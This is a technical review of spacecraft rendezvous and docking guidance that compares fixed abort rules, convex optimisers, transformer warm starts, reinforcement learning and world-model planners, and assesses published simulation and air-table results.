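# Safety Assurance of AI Guidance for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Docking, and the Role of Fixed Abort Rules

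## How two spacecraft meet and where the two safety layers sit

Rendezvous is the series of manoeuvres that brings two spacecraft to the same place in orbit at the same time and at nearly the same velocity. Docking is the next step, in which they join. Crews and cargo reach space stations this way, and satellite repair and debris removal also depend on rendezvous. In most missions one spacecraft, the chaser, does all the manoeuvring, while the other, the target, stays in its orbit.

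Neil Armstrong and Dave Scott carried out the first docking on 16 March 1966 and flew the rendezvous by hand, according to *Automated Rendezvous and Docking of Spacecraft*. Crews still sometimes fly manually, as on the Artemis II mission, when NASA had the crew steer their Orion capsule through about 70 minutes of approaches and retreats around a spent rocket stage. But software took over routine traffic long ago. Fehse (1999), in *Control tasks in automatic rendezvous and docking of spacecraft*, already described Russian, European and Japanese vehicles that would approach and leave the International Space Station automatically, with the American Space Shuttle as the semi-automatic exception.

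Most docking software calculates its path from written equations. Some newer software instead uses a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that engineers set by training it on simulated or recorded approaches. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the spacecraft will do in every situation. Designers therefore pair the guidance software with a much simpler set of fixed rules that breaks off the approach when the chaser crosses a limit. How well this works depends partly on orbital mechanics, which makes breaking off an approach harder than it sounds.

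### From phasing to contact

Three functions run on the chaser throughout the rendezvous. Navigation estimates where the chaser is, guidance chooses the path, and control fires the thrusters to follow it. *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous* (Banker, Wozniak and colleagues, 2026) divides the work the same way. The functions run in a loop, in which each new position estimate leads to a new command, which changes the position. A navigation error therefore affects guidance, control and the chaser's actual position.

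*The phases of a rendezvous mission* (2009) divides a flight into launch, phasing, far range rendezvous, close range rendezvous and mating. The textbook chapter *Orbital Rendezvous* divides the middle of the flight slightly more finely and gives figures for it.

Launch puts the chaser in the target's orbital plane but at a lower altitude. Lower orbits are faster, so the chaser catches up by coasting, which engineers call phasing. A chaser 150 km below the space station gains up to 1,400 km on it with every orbit and needs about two days to close the gap in the worst case. Ground controllers usually direct phasing, using tracking data from radar and relay satellites. For a recent crewed flight, Starlust's *NASA's SpaceX Crew-12 joins Expedition 74 aboard ISS after successful docking* lists seven burns in under eight hours of a 34-hour journey.

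Homing begins about 50 km from the target. The chaser's own sensors must now detect the target, and navigation switches from tracking the chaser's position above the Earth to tracking its position relative to the target. In the textbook's worked example, a Shuttle flying 10 km below the station starts its transfer 33.6 km behind it and arrives at a hold point 3 km behind. At a hold point, the chaser stops relative to the target so that controllers and software can check the chaser's condition before it continues.

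From there, the closing phase brings the chaser to within a few hundred metres of the target, and here safer paths start to require more fuel. The chaser can hop forward along a looping path that drifts steadily towards the target, or it can follow a closed ellipse. The ellipse needs about 4.7 times as much velocity change as a single-loop transfer over the same distance. But if control fails on the ellipse, the chaser coasts back to where it began, whereas on the looping path it keeps drifting and might hit the target.

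Final approach starts at the edge of the keep-out zone, which for the space station is a sphere of 200 m radius. Each ellipse takes a full orbit, about 91.5 minutes at the station, which is too slow for the last stretch. The chaser instead flies more or less straight at the docking port inside an approach corridor, correcting its path with thrusters. This deliberately puts it on a collision course. *Orbital Rendezvous* calls this the most critical part of the mission, one in which minor errors can cause accidents. The chaser must make contact fast enough for the latches to catch before the two vehicles bounce apart, but slowly enough that the impact doesn't damage them. Some vehicles avoid this problem by berthing, in which the chaser stops alongside and a robotic arm catches it.

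SpaceX's Dragon capsule follows this pattern. SpaceX describes a series of burns that bring Dragon closer, then navigation relative to the station, then an autonomous approach along the docking axis. On the first docking of the crew version, NASA had the capsule fly to 150 m, reverse to 180 m, and begin its final docking sequence from 20 m. The capsule had to demonstrate with this reversal that it could back away before anyone relied on it to dock.

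### The target-centred frame and the equations of motion

Engineers describe the chaser's position in coordinates centered on the target, with axes that turn as the target orbits the Earth. From here on, x points away from the Earth, y along the target's direction of flight, and z across the orbit. A chaser at x = −100 m, y = 0 is 100 m directly below the target, and one at x = 0, y = −200 m is 200 m behind it on the same orbit. Engineers often call the line of flight through the target the V-bar and the vertical line through it the R-bar.

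The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, which W. H. Clohessy and R. S. Wiltshire published in 1960, give the chaser's acceleration in this frame:

x'' = 3n²x + 2ny' + ax

y'' = −2nx' + ay

z'' = −n²z + az

One prime marks a velocity and two mark an acceleration. The thrusters supply the accelerations ax, ay and az. The constant n is the target's mean motion, the angle in radians it sweeps around the Earth each second. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) uses n = 0.001027 rad/s. One orbit then takes 2π/n, or 6,118 seconds, a little longer than the space station takes.

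Each remaining term has a physical meaning.

- **3n²x** pushes the chaser away from the target's altitude. Above the target, gravity is weaker and the outward swing of the rotating frame is stronger, so the chaser tends to rise further. Below the target it tends to sink.
- **2ny'** turns forward motion into upward acceleration, and **−2nx'** turns upward motion into backward acceleration. These are Coriolis terms, which appear because the frame itself rotates.
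- **−n²z** pulls the chaser back towards the plane of the target's orbit, so that any sideways offset swings from one side to the other and back once per orbit.

The orbital terms are small. A chaser moving forward at 0.1 m/s has an upward acceleration of about 0.0002 m/s². The example spacecraft in Dunlap and colleagues' paper has a mass of 12 kg and 1 newton of thrust per axis, so it can accelerate at 0.083 m/s², about 400 times as much. Working thrusters can easily overcome the orbital terms, but those terms always act, and they are the only source of acceleration once the thrusters stop.

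The equations hold only if the target is on a circular orbit, the spacecraft lose little mass as they burn fuel, and the distance between them is small compared with their distance from the centre of the Earth. The distance must be small because the derivation replaces the true curve of gravity with a straight line, so Dunlap and colleagues cap the separation at 10 km. That range covers the part of an approach where collisions happen, at least for targets on near-circular orbits. Other cases need a fuller model, such as the nonlinear one that Banker and colleagues adopt.

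### Why a push forward leaves the chaser behind

Suppose the chaser sits still on the target's orbit and its thrusters give it a single push of 0.1 m/s in the direction of flight. With no thrust afterwards, the equations have an exact solution:

x(t) = (2v/n)(1 − cos nt)

y(t) = (4v/n) sin nt − 3vt

Here v is the speed added by the push. For the first twelve minutes the chaser moves forward, by about 46 m. It also climbs, and because a higher orbit is slower, it then starts to fall back. After about 21 minutes it is 138 m directly above its starting point. When the orbit is complete, it has come down to its original height and the sine term has returned to zero. Only the drift remains, which leaves the chaser 3 × 0.1 × 6,118, or about 1,835 m, behind where it started.

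In *Meet me up in space!*, Austin recounts how James McDivitt, piloting Gemini IV in 1965, saw his spent booster about 120 m away, pointed the capsule at it and fired the thrusters. The booster seemed to move down and away. He tried several more times with similar results. Austin adds that aiming straight at the target does work within about 100 feet (30 m), because the chaser arrives before the drift has built up. Even at that range the chaser needs to correct its path, because the last 20 m take 200 seconds at 0.1 m/s, and an uncorrected chaser would rise about 4 m in that time, enough to miss a docking port.

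By the same arithmetic, the most obvious safety rule, braking when something looks wrong, can be unsafe. Suppose a chaser approaching from behind brakes 200 m from the target and then fires no more. If it stops perfectly, it stays where it is. If the braking falls short by 1.1 cm/s, the chaser drifts forward about 5 m, climbs, and drops back by some 200 m per orbit, which is harmless. Overshooting by the same 1.1 cm/s is dangerous, because the chaser backs away a few metres, sinks to a lower and faster orbit, moves forward, and rises to the target's position one orbit later.

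This is an idealised case, with no air drag and no intervention for 102 minutes. It still shows that a chaser can be unsafe even when its closing speed is zero or its distance from the target is growing. Its safety depends on the combination of height and forward speed. In the general solution, the chaser drifts along the orbit at an average rate of −(3y'₀ + 6nx₀), where the subscript 0 marks starting values. The drift is zero only when y'₀ = −2nx₀. If the starting position and vertical speed are also suitable, the chaser then circles the target on a closed ellipse without using fuel. Dunlap and colleagues use such ellipses as parking orbits for a spacecraft with a fault.

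A chaser that stops directly above or below the target drifts away. If it stops 100 m below, the 3n²x term pulls it down and it moves nearly 3.8 km ahead of the target in one orbit. This drift happens to carry it clear, but it also means that holding position below a space station takes constant thrust, while holding position on the station's own orbit takes very little. An abort therefore has to be a planned manoeuvre, with a direction and size that suit the chaser's position when it begins.

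### A layer that docks and a layer that can only stop

Separate layers handle guidance and aborts. The guidance layer uses the navigation estimate to produce a path or thrust command for docking, taking into account fuel, time, lighting and the geometry of the port. It can be as complex as the job requires. The abort layer is much simpler and compares a few measured quantities (distance, closing speed, position and attitude) with stored limits, some of which tighten as the range shrinks. If the chaser crosses a limit, the abort layer cuts guidance off from the thrusters and starts the abort manoeuvre. It cannot dock the chaser or judge which path is best.

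According to Dunlap and colleagues, separating the primary controller from the safety system lets a designer isolate the unverified parts of the system. The primary controller can be anything from a human operator to an autonomous program, because the safety system does not depend on how it works internally. They arrange the responses in steps. Plan A is the primary controller. Plan B is a run-time filter that adjusts unsafe commands while the approach continues. Plan C switches to a backup controller until a stated condition is met, and Plan D acts only to prevent the loss of the spacecraft. The abort layer belongs with Plan C because it ends the approach, and another cannot begin until a person or a separate procedure permits it.

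Keeping the abort rules separate from the guidance lets a team retrain or replace the guidance without rewriting the rules. But because the rules don't take the guidance layer's plan into account, they will sometimes break off an approach that would have ended well. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, note that safeguards which switch controllers can be more conservative than those which modify commands. The argument for accepting a blunt rule is that a false abort wastes fuel and time, perhaps a day, while a missed abort can destroy both spacecraft.

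The abort rule's safety guarantee holds only if its measurements are accurate. If the guidance and the abort layer rely on the same range estimate, an error in that estimate will affect both. The standard example of this danger is NASA's DART spacecraft, which ran into its target in 2005.

### Automatic, autonomous, learned and deterministic

The difference between *automatic* and *autonomous* matters for safety, though people use both words loosely. An approach is automatic when no pilot steers it. *Orbital Rendezvous* calls an approach autonomous when ground control does not intervene. An approach that a crew flies by hand without help from the ground is therefore autonomous but not automatic. Research on AI often uses "autonomy" more broadly, to mean software's ability to make decisions that people used to make.

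Both automatic and autonomous guidance can be either model-based or learned. *Model-based* guidance computes its path from equations of motion, such as those above, and from explicit constraints. *Learned* guidance gets its path or thrust from a trained neural network. Russian and European cargo craft docked automatically without neural networks. Banker and colleagues argue that researchers have turned to learning because model-based methods can degrade when several spacecraft interact, the dynamics are strongly nonlinear or the sensor data is poor. Their own learned guidance is still in development. According to Hobbs and colleagues, early experiments in AI spacecraft control have concentrated on attitude, the direction a spacecraft points, probably because attitude control is easier to train and a mistake is less likely to wreck anything.

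Taken literally, the word "deterministic" does not separate fixed rules from AI, although engineers often use it that way. A deterministic program returns the same output whenever it receives the same input, and so does a trained network whose weights are frozen. Hobbs and colleagues describe trained control networks as typically static and deterministic. Software that kept learning in flight could return different outputs for the same input. Trained control networks are also not huge. Hobbs and colleagues report that they usually have two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes each. With six inputs and three outputs, that makes between about 1,300 and 1.3 million weights.

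Engineers can check a fixed abort rule more thoroughly than a neural network. For example, an engineer can read the rule "abort if the closing speed exceeds the limit for this distance", see every quantity it depends on, and test it on both sides of every threshold. A network has no such short list of thresholds to test. Repeating one input shows only that the network's output for that input is stable, and sensor noise means the same input hardly ever recurs in flight. Dividing each of six position and velocity values into just 100 steps gives a trillion combinations, and testing them all would still not guarantee what happens between them. Mathematical proof could in principle cover the gaps, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that formal verification of neural networks still works only for small state spaces and short time horizons, which is not enough for complex spacecraft control.

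Model-based guidance falls somewhere between. Engineers can inspect its equations and constraints, but a program that solves an optimisation problem on board may still have too many possible inputs to test them all. Even for a rule that passes every test, the tests show only that it triggers at the limit engineers set. They cannot show whether that limit is right, because that depends on orbits, thrusters and sensor errors.

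## How the guidance chooses a path: optimisers, neural networks and mixtures

An abort rule takes effect only after the guidance has brought the chaser to a limit. How often that happens, and how fast the chaser is moving at the time, depends on how the guidance chooses its path. Some guidance software solves an optimisation problem in flight, and some runs a trained neural network that commands the thrusters directly. Mixed designs use a network to suggest a path and an optimiser to correct it. All three types turn an estimate of the chaser's position, velocity and usually attitude into thrust commands, but they compute those commands differently and so fail in different ways.

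### An approach written as an optimisation problem

An optimiser needs something to minimise and a list of conditions that the answer must meet. In docking, engineers usually minimise fuel, which they measure as the total change in velocity that the thrusters supply. Wijayatunga, Guinane and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomous, End-to-End, Convex-Based Framework for Close-Range Rendezvous*, describe a recent example called CORTEX, which they tested on a simulated 500 kg servicing spacecraft. In simplified form, CORTEX looks for a series of velocity changes that makes the sum

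|Δv₁| + |Δv₂| + … + |Δv_N|

as small as possible while meeting these conditions at every step k:

- The position r_k and the velocity follow from those of the previous step through the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations.
- |Δv_k| ≤ a Δt, where a is the largest acceleration the thrusters can give and Δt is the length of the step.
- |r_k| ≥ R while the chaser flies around the target, where R is the radius of the keep-out zone.
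- d · r_k ≥ |r_k| cos α on the final approach, where d is a unit vector along the docking axis and α is the half-angle of the approach corridor.

The path must also begin at the chaser's present position and end at the docking point, and the thrusters must not blow exhaust at the target. In the main simulated test, the final approach lasts 4.5 minutes and is divided into 10-second steps, so the solver must find 27 velocity changes with three components each, or 81 numbers.

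Most of these conditions are convex, meaning that if two paths satisfy them, any weighted average of the two does too. In a convex problem, a solver that keeps moving towards better paths reaches the best one in a fairly predictable time. The keep-out condition removes these advantages because it is not convex. One path may pass the target on the left and another on the right, and their average goes straight through the target.

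CORTEX avoids this difficulty by first solving the problem without the keep-out zone. Wherever the resulting path cuts into the zone, it places a flat wall against the sphere, requires the chaser to stay on the outer side, and solves again. It repeats this until the path settles. Each round is a convex problem, so it can be solved quickly. Engineers call this sequential convex programming. Its weakness is that the first path largely determines the last one. If the first path runs to the left of the target, the final one will probably pass on the left too, even if passing on the right would have used less fuel.

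The planner also works with tighter limits than the real ones, to leave room for error. It plans for 20% less thrust than the spacecraft has, a keep-out radius 20% larger than the real one, and a corridor with half the real angle. Ten metres from the target, the real corridor has a radius of 1.76 m, and the planned path stays within 0.87 m of the axis.

### Re-solving as the chaser moves

Thrusters never deliver exactly the push the software commands, so a path computed once soon goes out of date. The standard remedy is model predictive control, which Garab (2026) sets out in its general form in *Real-Time Model Predictive Control Algorithms for Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance*. At each step, the software uses the latest navigation estimate to compute the best series of commands over a fixed number of steps ahead, but sends only the first command to the thrusters. At the next step, it discards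 the rest and solves again from the updated estimate.

The calculation takes little computing during the mission, because engineers can prepare nearly all of its matrices beforehand, but it is numerically difficult. Without thrust, relative motion in orbit does not die away, so the effect of an early command is still large at the end of the plan. For a plan of 40 steps, Garab calculates that the most sensitive direction is about 14 million times as steep as the least sensitive one. Simple gradient-following solvers stall on this problem, so the choice of solver matters even when the equations are right.

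Re-solving does not by itself keep the chaser inside its corridor. As Garab notes, ordinary linear predictive control corrects a disturbance after it has happened, and the chaser may leave the corridor for a while first. A variant called tube model predictive control closes this gap. It treats the chaser's real state as a planned state plus an error e, and commands the thrust

u = v − Ke

where v is the planned command and K is a fixed matrix of gains that engineers compute before flight. From one step to the next, the error then changes as

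e_next = (A − BK)e + w

Here A describes one step of orbital motion without thrust, B the effect of thrust, and w the disturbance. Engineers choose K so that A − BK makes errors shrink. A limited disturbance can then cause only a limited error. Engineers calculate the largest possible error and narrow the planner's corridor by that amount, so the real chaser stays inside the original corridor. The proof covers only disturbances no larger than the engineers assumed. If they allowed for air drag and slightly weak thrusters, it does not cover a thruster stuck open or a range estimate that is off by 20 m.

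CORTEX re-solves its optimisation problem every 30 seconds, looking only as far as the next point on its reference path. Each solve takes about 38 milliseconds on a laptop. To keep it that short, Wijayatunga and colleagues omitted the keep-out zone and the exhaust rule from this step and rely on the margins in the reference path to cover both. After each step, the software plans a new reference path if the chaser has crossed one of the tightened limits, or aborts to a safe orbit if it has crossed one of the true limits.

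### When the solver returns no path

A solver can fail because the problem has no solution or because time runs out. A problem has no solution when its conditions contradict each other. For example, if a disturbance has pushed the chaser out of the corridor and the corridor condition applies to its present position, no command can satisfy that condition. Designers avoid some of these failures by replacing a condition with a penalty for violating it. CORTEX does this with the condition that the chaser must reach the next point on the reference path, so a chaser too far behind to reach it still gets a command that brings it close. If the keep-out zone were also enforced by a penalty, the solver could choose a path through the zone to save fuel.

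With suitable conditions on the end of each plan, predictive control also guarantees that a problem with a solution now will have one at the next step, because the unused part of the old plan still works. If the solver runs late, the software can send the next command from the old plan. Both the guarantee and this fallback assume that the chaser moved as predicted, which is not the case after a missed burn, when the old plan starts from the wrong place.

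Planning a whole new reference path takes longer. CORTEX needs a median of 31 seconds on a laptop, and the chaser first cancels its velocity relative to the target. On the final approach it moves at about 5 cm/s on average, so with an acceleration of 2.4 mm/s² it needs about 22 seconds and half a metre to stop. The wait that follows is fairly harmless at this range. By the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, a chaser that stops 15 m below the target sinks less than 3 cm in 31 seconds, although a leftover speed of 1 cm/s would carry it another 31 cm. A slower flight computer would lengthen the wait and increase the drift.

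The retreat in CORTEX is more worrying because the planner that computes the approach also computes the path to the safe orbit. A fault in the solver could therefore prevent both. An abort layer with its own stored manoeuvre does not have this weakness.

### CORTEX in simulation and on an air table

Wijayatunga and colleagues tested CORTEX with Monte Carlo simulation, running 100 simulated approaches with randomly drawn errors at each of two error levels. At the lower level, none needed a new path. At the higher level, which included missed burns, 80 approaches went to plan, 12 needed a new reference path and 8 aborted.

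For the higher level, the paper's abstract gives final errors of 36.85 ± 44.46 mm in position and 1.25 ± 2.26 mm/s in velocity. Its detailed results give smaller errors of 31.26 ± 24.17 mm and 0.52 ± 0.80 mm/s, and the paper does not explain the difference. Both sets of figures put a typical approach within a few centimetres of its aim point. The wide spreads come from a small number of bad runs. In the detailed results, one approach in a hundred ended about 12 cm or more from its aim point, and the docking mechanism must be able to handle errors of that size too.

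The team then ran 18 trials on an air-bearing table, a 3 × 2 m granite slab on which test vehicles float almost without friction on a thin film of air. In the ten normal trials, the final errors were 6.25 ± 5.35 mm and 2.35 ± 1.68 mm/s. In the eight off-nominal trials, the team added thruster noise, cut the thrust for 20 seconds, pushed the vehicle or let it enter the keep-out zone. The vehicle recovered in five of these trials and aborted in three. The final errors for the off-nominal trials were 8.09 ± 5.29 mm and 2.23 ± 1.72 mm/s.

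These trials show that the planning and the thruster commands work together on real hardware. They provide little evidence about navigation, because a motion-capture system in the room measured the vehicles' positions to within a millimetre, whereas a spacecraft would have to use cameras. The vehicles also moved in only two dimensions, without the orbital drift that makes a failed approach dangerous.

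The CORTEX paper states that every trial either recovered or aborted before the vehicle entered an unsafe region. That claim is too favourable, because CORTEX begins an abort only after the chaser has crossed a true limit, and one of the three aborts followed a keep-out violation. In the simulations, the software checks for a crossed limit once per 30-second step, during which a chaser moving at 5 cm/s travels 1.5 m. A separate abort layer can check far more often, since its comparisons take almost no computing time.

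### A network proposes and an optimiser corrects

A sequential optimiser's result depends heavily on the first path it is given, so a better first guess, called a warm start, should give a better result. Engineers usually get one by solving an easier, convex version of the problem that ignores the keep-out zone. Guffanti, D'Amico and Gammelli (2023) used a neural network instead in *Transformers for Trajectory Optimization with Application to Spacecraft Rendezvous*.

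A Stanford University team based the Autonomous Rendezvous Transformer on the type of neural network behind chatbots. A transformer takes in a sequence and predicts what comes next. Here the sequence is a path of 100 steps, each with four entries: the chaser's state, its velocity change, the fuel needed from there to the end, and the number of remaining steps that break the keep-out limit. The team created 400,000 examples by solving the approach to the International Space Station with different starting orbits and flight times. They trained the network on 90% of the examples to reproduce the optimiser's choices.

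In flight, the software would request a path with low fuel use and zero violations. The network predicts the first velocity change, then either the network predicts the chaser's resulting position or the software calculates it from the known equations of motion. This cycle repeats to the end of the path. On simple transfers without an obstacle, the root-mean-square position error was 141 m when the network predicted the positions and 16 m when the software calculated them.

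Guffanti and colleagues found that the network's paths usually came close to the requested number of violations but sometimes missed it, so requesting zero does not guarantee zero. They therefore pass each path to a sequential optimiser, which adjusts it until it meets the keep-out condition. This enforces the limit only when the optimiser succeeds, and it failed slightly more often when started from the network's path than from the best convex guess, by up to about half a percentage point. The limit also applies only at the path's 100 steps, which are about one to three minutes apart over one to three orbits. Between steps, the chaser's safety depends on the 15 to 20 m margin around the station. The optimiser also searches only near the network's path for the one that uses the least fuel, so a path elsewhere may use less.

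The network's warm starts mainly saved fuel. Compared with the convex guesses, they reduced the fuel used above a theoretical minimum by more than 20% on average, and by as much as 80% in some of the hardest cases, where the convex guess spent up to 40% of its steps inside the keep-out zone. Total computing time stayed at about 2 seconds, because the network took longer to produce its guess but the optimiser then needed fewer rounds. The test favoured good guesses, since the team had deliberately limited how far the optimiser could move from its starting path.

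In this arrangement, a bad suggestion from the network normally wastes fuel or time, and the optimiser still enforces the limits. It becomes a safety problem when the chaser needs a new path quickly and the solver cannot find one from the network's suggestion. *Towards Robust Spacecraft Trajectory Optimization via Transformers* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2024) adds a check for that case. Before the optimiser starts, the software compares the suggested path's fuel use and limit violations with the values it requested from the network. A large gap is a sign that the situation is unlike the training examples, so the software uses a conventional guess instead.

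The same team also made the problem harder by requiring passive safety, which means the chaser must miss the target for a stated time even if its thrusters stop at any step, with a margin for navigation error. In simulation, the network's warm starts gave objective values up to 30% lower than conventional warm starts did and cut the number of cases without a solution by up to 50%.

Work from 2025 widened the range of problems. Takubo and Pavone (2025), in *Agile Tradespace Exploration for Space Rendezvous Mission Design via Transformers*, trained one network for many target orbits and flight times. It produces a whole set of paths at once, so mission designers can compare fuel with flight time and send the promising ones to an optimiser. This is less risky than steering a chaser, because it happens on the ground, long before launch, and people review the result. In *Language-Conditioned Safe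 Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025), a transformer generates the warm start from an instruction in ordinary language. The network takes negligible time, whereas a conventional guess that respects passive safety needs an extra optimisation of 5 to 7 seconds.

### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning removes the optimiser from the flight software. A neural network, called a policy, takes in the navigation estimate and outputs a thrust command. During training, the policy flies a very large number of simulated approaches. A formula called the reward scores every step, and the training program adjusts the network to raise the total score.

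Reinforcement learning can pursue the same goal as an optimiser. Banker and colleagues describe an earlier study that used it to minimise a standard optimal-control cost made up of position error, speed and thrust. An optimiser requires every answer to meet its limits, but a reward usually includes a limit as one more term in a sum, where a large enough gain in other terms can outweigh it.

In *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*, Eddy, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe how much the details of training matter. They trained a policy to dock a 12-tonne capsule with a simulated space station, as a baseline for their own method. At first, the policy made 20 decisions a second for up to 360 seconds. Reinforcement learning normally discounts later rewards, here by a factor of 0.995 per decision. After 7,200 decisions, the docking bonus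 had shrunk to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of its value, too little to affect training. The team cut the rate to one decision a second and raised the factor to 0.997, which leaves about a third of the bonus after 360 decisions.

Until the team added a reward for closing the distance, policies with 20 million steps of training learned to stop leaving the area but never approached the station, because staying back scored better under the reward formula. The team also stopped ending an attempt when the capsule hit the station, and instead deducted 2 points for each second of contact. Docking earned 1,000 points, so ten seconds inside the station's structure cancelled only 2% of that reward. The finished policy touched the structure in 35% of its attempts at ports it had trained on. The light penalty may be part of the reason, although the team did not test that. The evaluation was stricter than the training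 and counted any contact as a failure.

Banker and colleagues think the field concentrates too much on the reward, and that the training settings, the choice of inputs and the order in which safety limits enter the training deserve as much attention.

*Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking* (Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez, 2026) describes a docking policy trained with 17 operational limits for Ice2Thrust, a European project on refuelling satellites. The limits include an approach corridor with a 30° half-angle and a maximum closing speed that depends on range. When the simulated chaser breaks a limit, the training program may end the attempt immediately, with a probability that depends on the size of the violation. An attempt that ends early earns no further reward, so training discourages violations even when the rest of the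 reward favours them. The team phased the limits in over the first half of training and gradually tightened the conditions for a successful capture.

The resulting network is small, with 75,273 parameters. It captured the target in 78.7 ± 21.1% of episodes and violated limits about a third as often as a linear quadratic regulator. This classical controller applies thrust in proportion to the chaser's deviation from a reference path. Its gains minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort. The regulator captured the target every time but broke limits on 33.1% of steps, because this sum cannot represent the wall of a corridor.

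Which of the two is safer depends on what the violations were. If the chaser retreats safely, a missed capture causes only a delay. But the 17 limits also cover resource budgets, and the pooled rate does not distinguish between slightly exceeding a budget and flying outside the corridor. If both rates count steps in the same way, the network still broke a limit on about 11% of steps, and an abort layer set to the same limits would probably stop many of its approaches. The comparison also favours the network. Predictive control would have been harder to beat because it can include most such limits as conditions.

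Arora and colleagues describe the finished product as a single network, with no reference path, onboard solver or supervisory monitor. It therefore needs little computation to run, but it lacks the monitor that would catch its errors.

### Copying an expert

Imitation learning doesn't use a reward. In *Imitation learning-based spacecraft rendezvous and docking method with Expert Demonstration*, Shao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 simulated approaches flown by a model predictive controller, each 2,500 steps long, and trained a transformer to reproduce the controller's commands. They chose the controller over human pilots as the expert because delayed reactions make a pilot's commands oscillate and waste fuel.

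A policy trained to copy demonstrations is prone to growing errors. A slightly wrong command puts the chaser in a slightly unfamiliar position, where the next command is likely to be worse. Over thousands of steps, the chaser can drift far outside the situations the demonstrations cover. Shao and colleagues counter this by tying each predicted command to the chaser's state and by combining predictions from successive steps. In their simulations, the policy docked accurately and coped with disturbances.

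They call the method model-free because the network contains no equations of motion, but the controller it copied does contain them, including the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations for position. The optimisation problem behind the demonstrations constrained only the motion and the thrust, with no corridor or keep-out zone. The demonstrations therefore contain no examples of staying inside a corridor when the direct route leads out of it, and the network cannot learn to do this by copying them.

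### Planning inside a learned simulator

Eddy and colleagues needed their baseline for a world model. This is a network that uses recent camera images, position and attitude readings, and thrust commands to predict what the chaser's sensors will measure next. Their version, Out-of-this-World-Model, has about 6.4 million parameters. They trained it on 500,000 steps of simulated flight, in which the capsule drifted at random, circled the station or tried to dock at one of five ports. About half of the docking attempts ended in collisions.

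The world model doesn't choose a path, so a planner works on top of it. The planner makes 128 random variations of its current plan, and the model predicts the outcome of each one over the next 64 steps. Each variation k gets a score R_k for how well it serves the docking goal, and then a weight

w_k = exp(R_k/λ) / Σ exp(R_j/λ)

The weighted average of the variations becomes the new plan. A small λ gives nearly all the weight to the best variation, while a large λ spreads the weight more evenly. The capsule carries out eight steps, and then the planner starts again. This is predictive control with a network in place of the equations of motion. Engineers can send the capsule to a different port by changing the goal in the score, without changing the network.

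Eddy and colleagues report a docking success rate of 53%, against 29% for ordinary reinforcement learning. They counted an attempt as a success if the capsule came within 1 m of the port and never touched the station. Actual docking in this simulator requires the capsule to come within 0.1 m and meet limits on speed, attitude and rotation.

| Result, with 50 attempts per port | World model and planner | Reinforcement learning |
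|---|---|---|
| Within 1 m without contact, all eight ports | 53% | 29% |
| Within 1 m without contact, five training ports | 61% | 36% |
| Within 1 m without contact, three new ports | 40% | 17% |
| Within 1 m, also meeting the limits on speed, attitude and rotation, training ports | 13% | 36% |
| Within 0.1 m, also meeting those limits, training ports | 3% | 11% |
| Contact with the station, training ports | 39% | 35% |
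| Contact with the station, new ports | 60% | 36% |

By the simulator's standard for docking, the world model succeeded in 3% of attempts at the ports in its training data. Its strength was in reaching ports that were absent from that data. The reinforcement-learning policy reached only one of these three ports, which faces the same way as two of its training ports. The policy also trained on far more experience, the equivalent of 260 days of simulated flight compared with about seven hours for the world model.

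Eddy and colleagues attribute the poor final approaches mostly to the planner's scoring, on which they spent much less effort than on the reward. They add, as context for the collision rates, that the planner kept heading for the port in every attempt, while the policy flew out of the area in 88% of attempts at each of the two ports on top of the station. A capsule that leaves cannot hit anything, which explains the gap in collision rates at the new ports better than it explains a 39% collision rate at familiar ones. The short planning horizon may also contribute. At 20 steps a second, 64 steps cover 3.2 seconds, in which this capsule can slow by only about 0.43 m/s. If it is moving towards a wall faster than that, the planner will predict the collision too late for the capsule to stop.

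The model's uncertainty might also help detect abnormal approaches. Its predictions became visibly worse when a second capsule appeared at the station, which never happened in the training data, and a simple threshold correctly classified 98% of 45 approaches as normal or abnormal. The team set the threshold using 25 normal approaches that were apparently also among the 45, so accuracy on new approaches would probably be lower.

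### What engineers have to trust

For an optimiser, engineers have to trust the equations of motion, the limits they wrote down and the solver, and they can examine each one separately. The optimiser also produces a complete path before the chaser flies it, so a short independent program can check that path against every limit without using any information about how the solver found it. The same is true of the mixed design. Its training data affect fuel use and computing time, and can cause the solver to fail, but a correct check will still reject any unsafe path.

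A policy network outputs only commands, so engineers have no planned path to check. If it was trained by reinforcement learning, they have to trust that the reward describes what they want and that the simulator resembles conditions in space. If it was trained by imitating an expert, they have to trust the expert and that the demonstrations cover the situations the chaser will meet. The world-model planner compares whole paths, but a neural network predicts those paths, so the network's errors affect any check on them.

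Optimisers and policy networks also fail differently. When an optimiser finds no path, it reports the failure immediately, and the software can treat this as grounds for an abort. A policy network returns a command in the same short time even when no safe command exists, so its computing time is predictable but it gives no such warning.

The main argument for learned guidance is that the equations used in classical guidance can be wrong. Shao and colleagues argue that model-based controllers then lose accuracy or waste fuel. Eddy and colleagues add that classical guidance cannot use camera images until separate software has converted them into positions. Using images directly is a real advantage, but the argument about models is weaker because all the learned designs above were trained in simulators that run on equations of motion. Any errors in those equations carry over into the trained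 network, where engineers can no longer correct them by editing a line.

### What has flown

The missions that docked automatically without neural networks left little for the software to decide, because they relied heavily on paths that people had approved on the ground beforehand (Guffanti and colleagues, 2023). One reason, according to Garab, is that a fixed sequence of manoeuvres is straightforward to certify, though it copes badly with surprises. In 2024, Stanford University's *Designing spacecraft that operate like self-driving cars* presented the Autonomous Rendezvous Transformer, which D'Amico expected to have "a long journey" before a test in space.

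Related methods have since run in orbit on a much safer vehicle, Astrobee, a cube-shaped NASA robot that uses fans to fly inside the International Space Station. *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (2025) reports the first use in space of a network that supplies warm starts. The test used the full mixed design, with an optimiser (a sequential convex solver) enforcing the safety limits. The network cut the number of solver rounds by 60% in cases that involved rotation, and by 50% in cases with obstacles like those in its training data.

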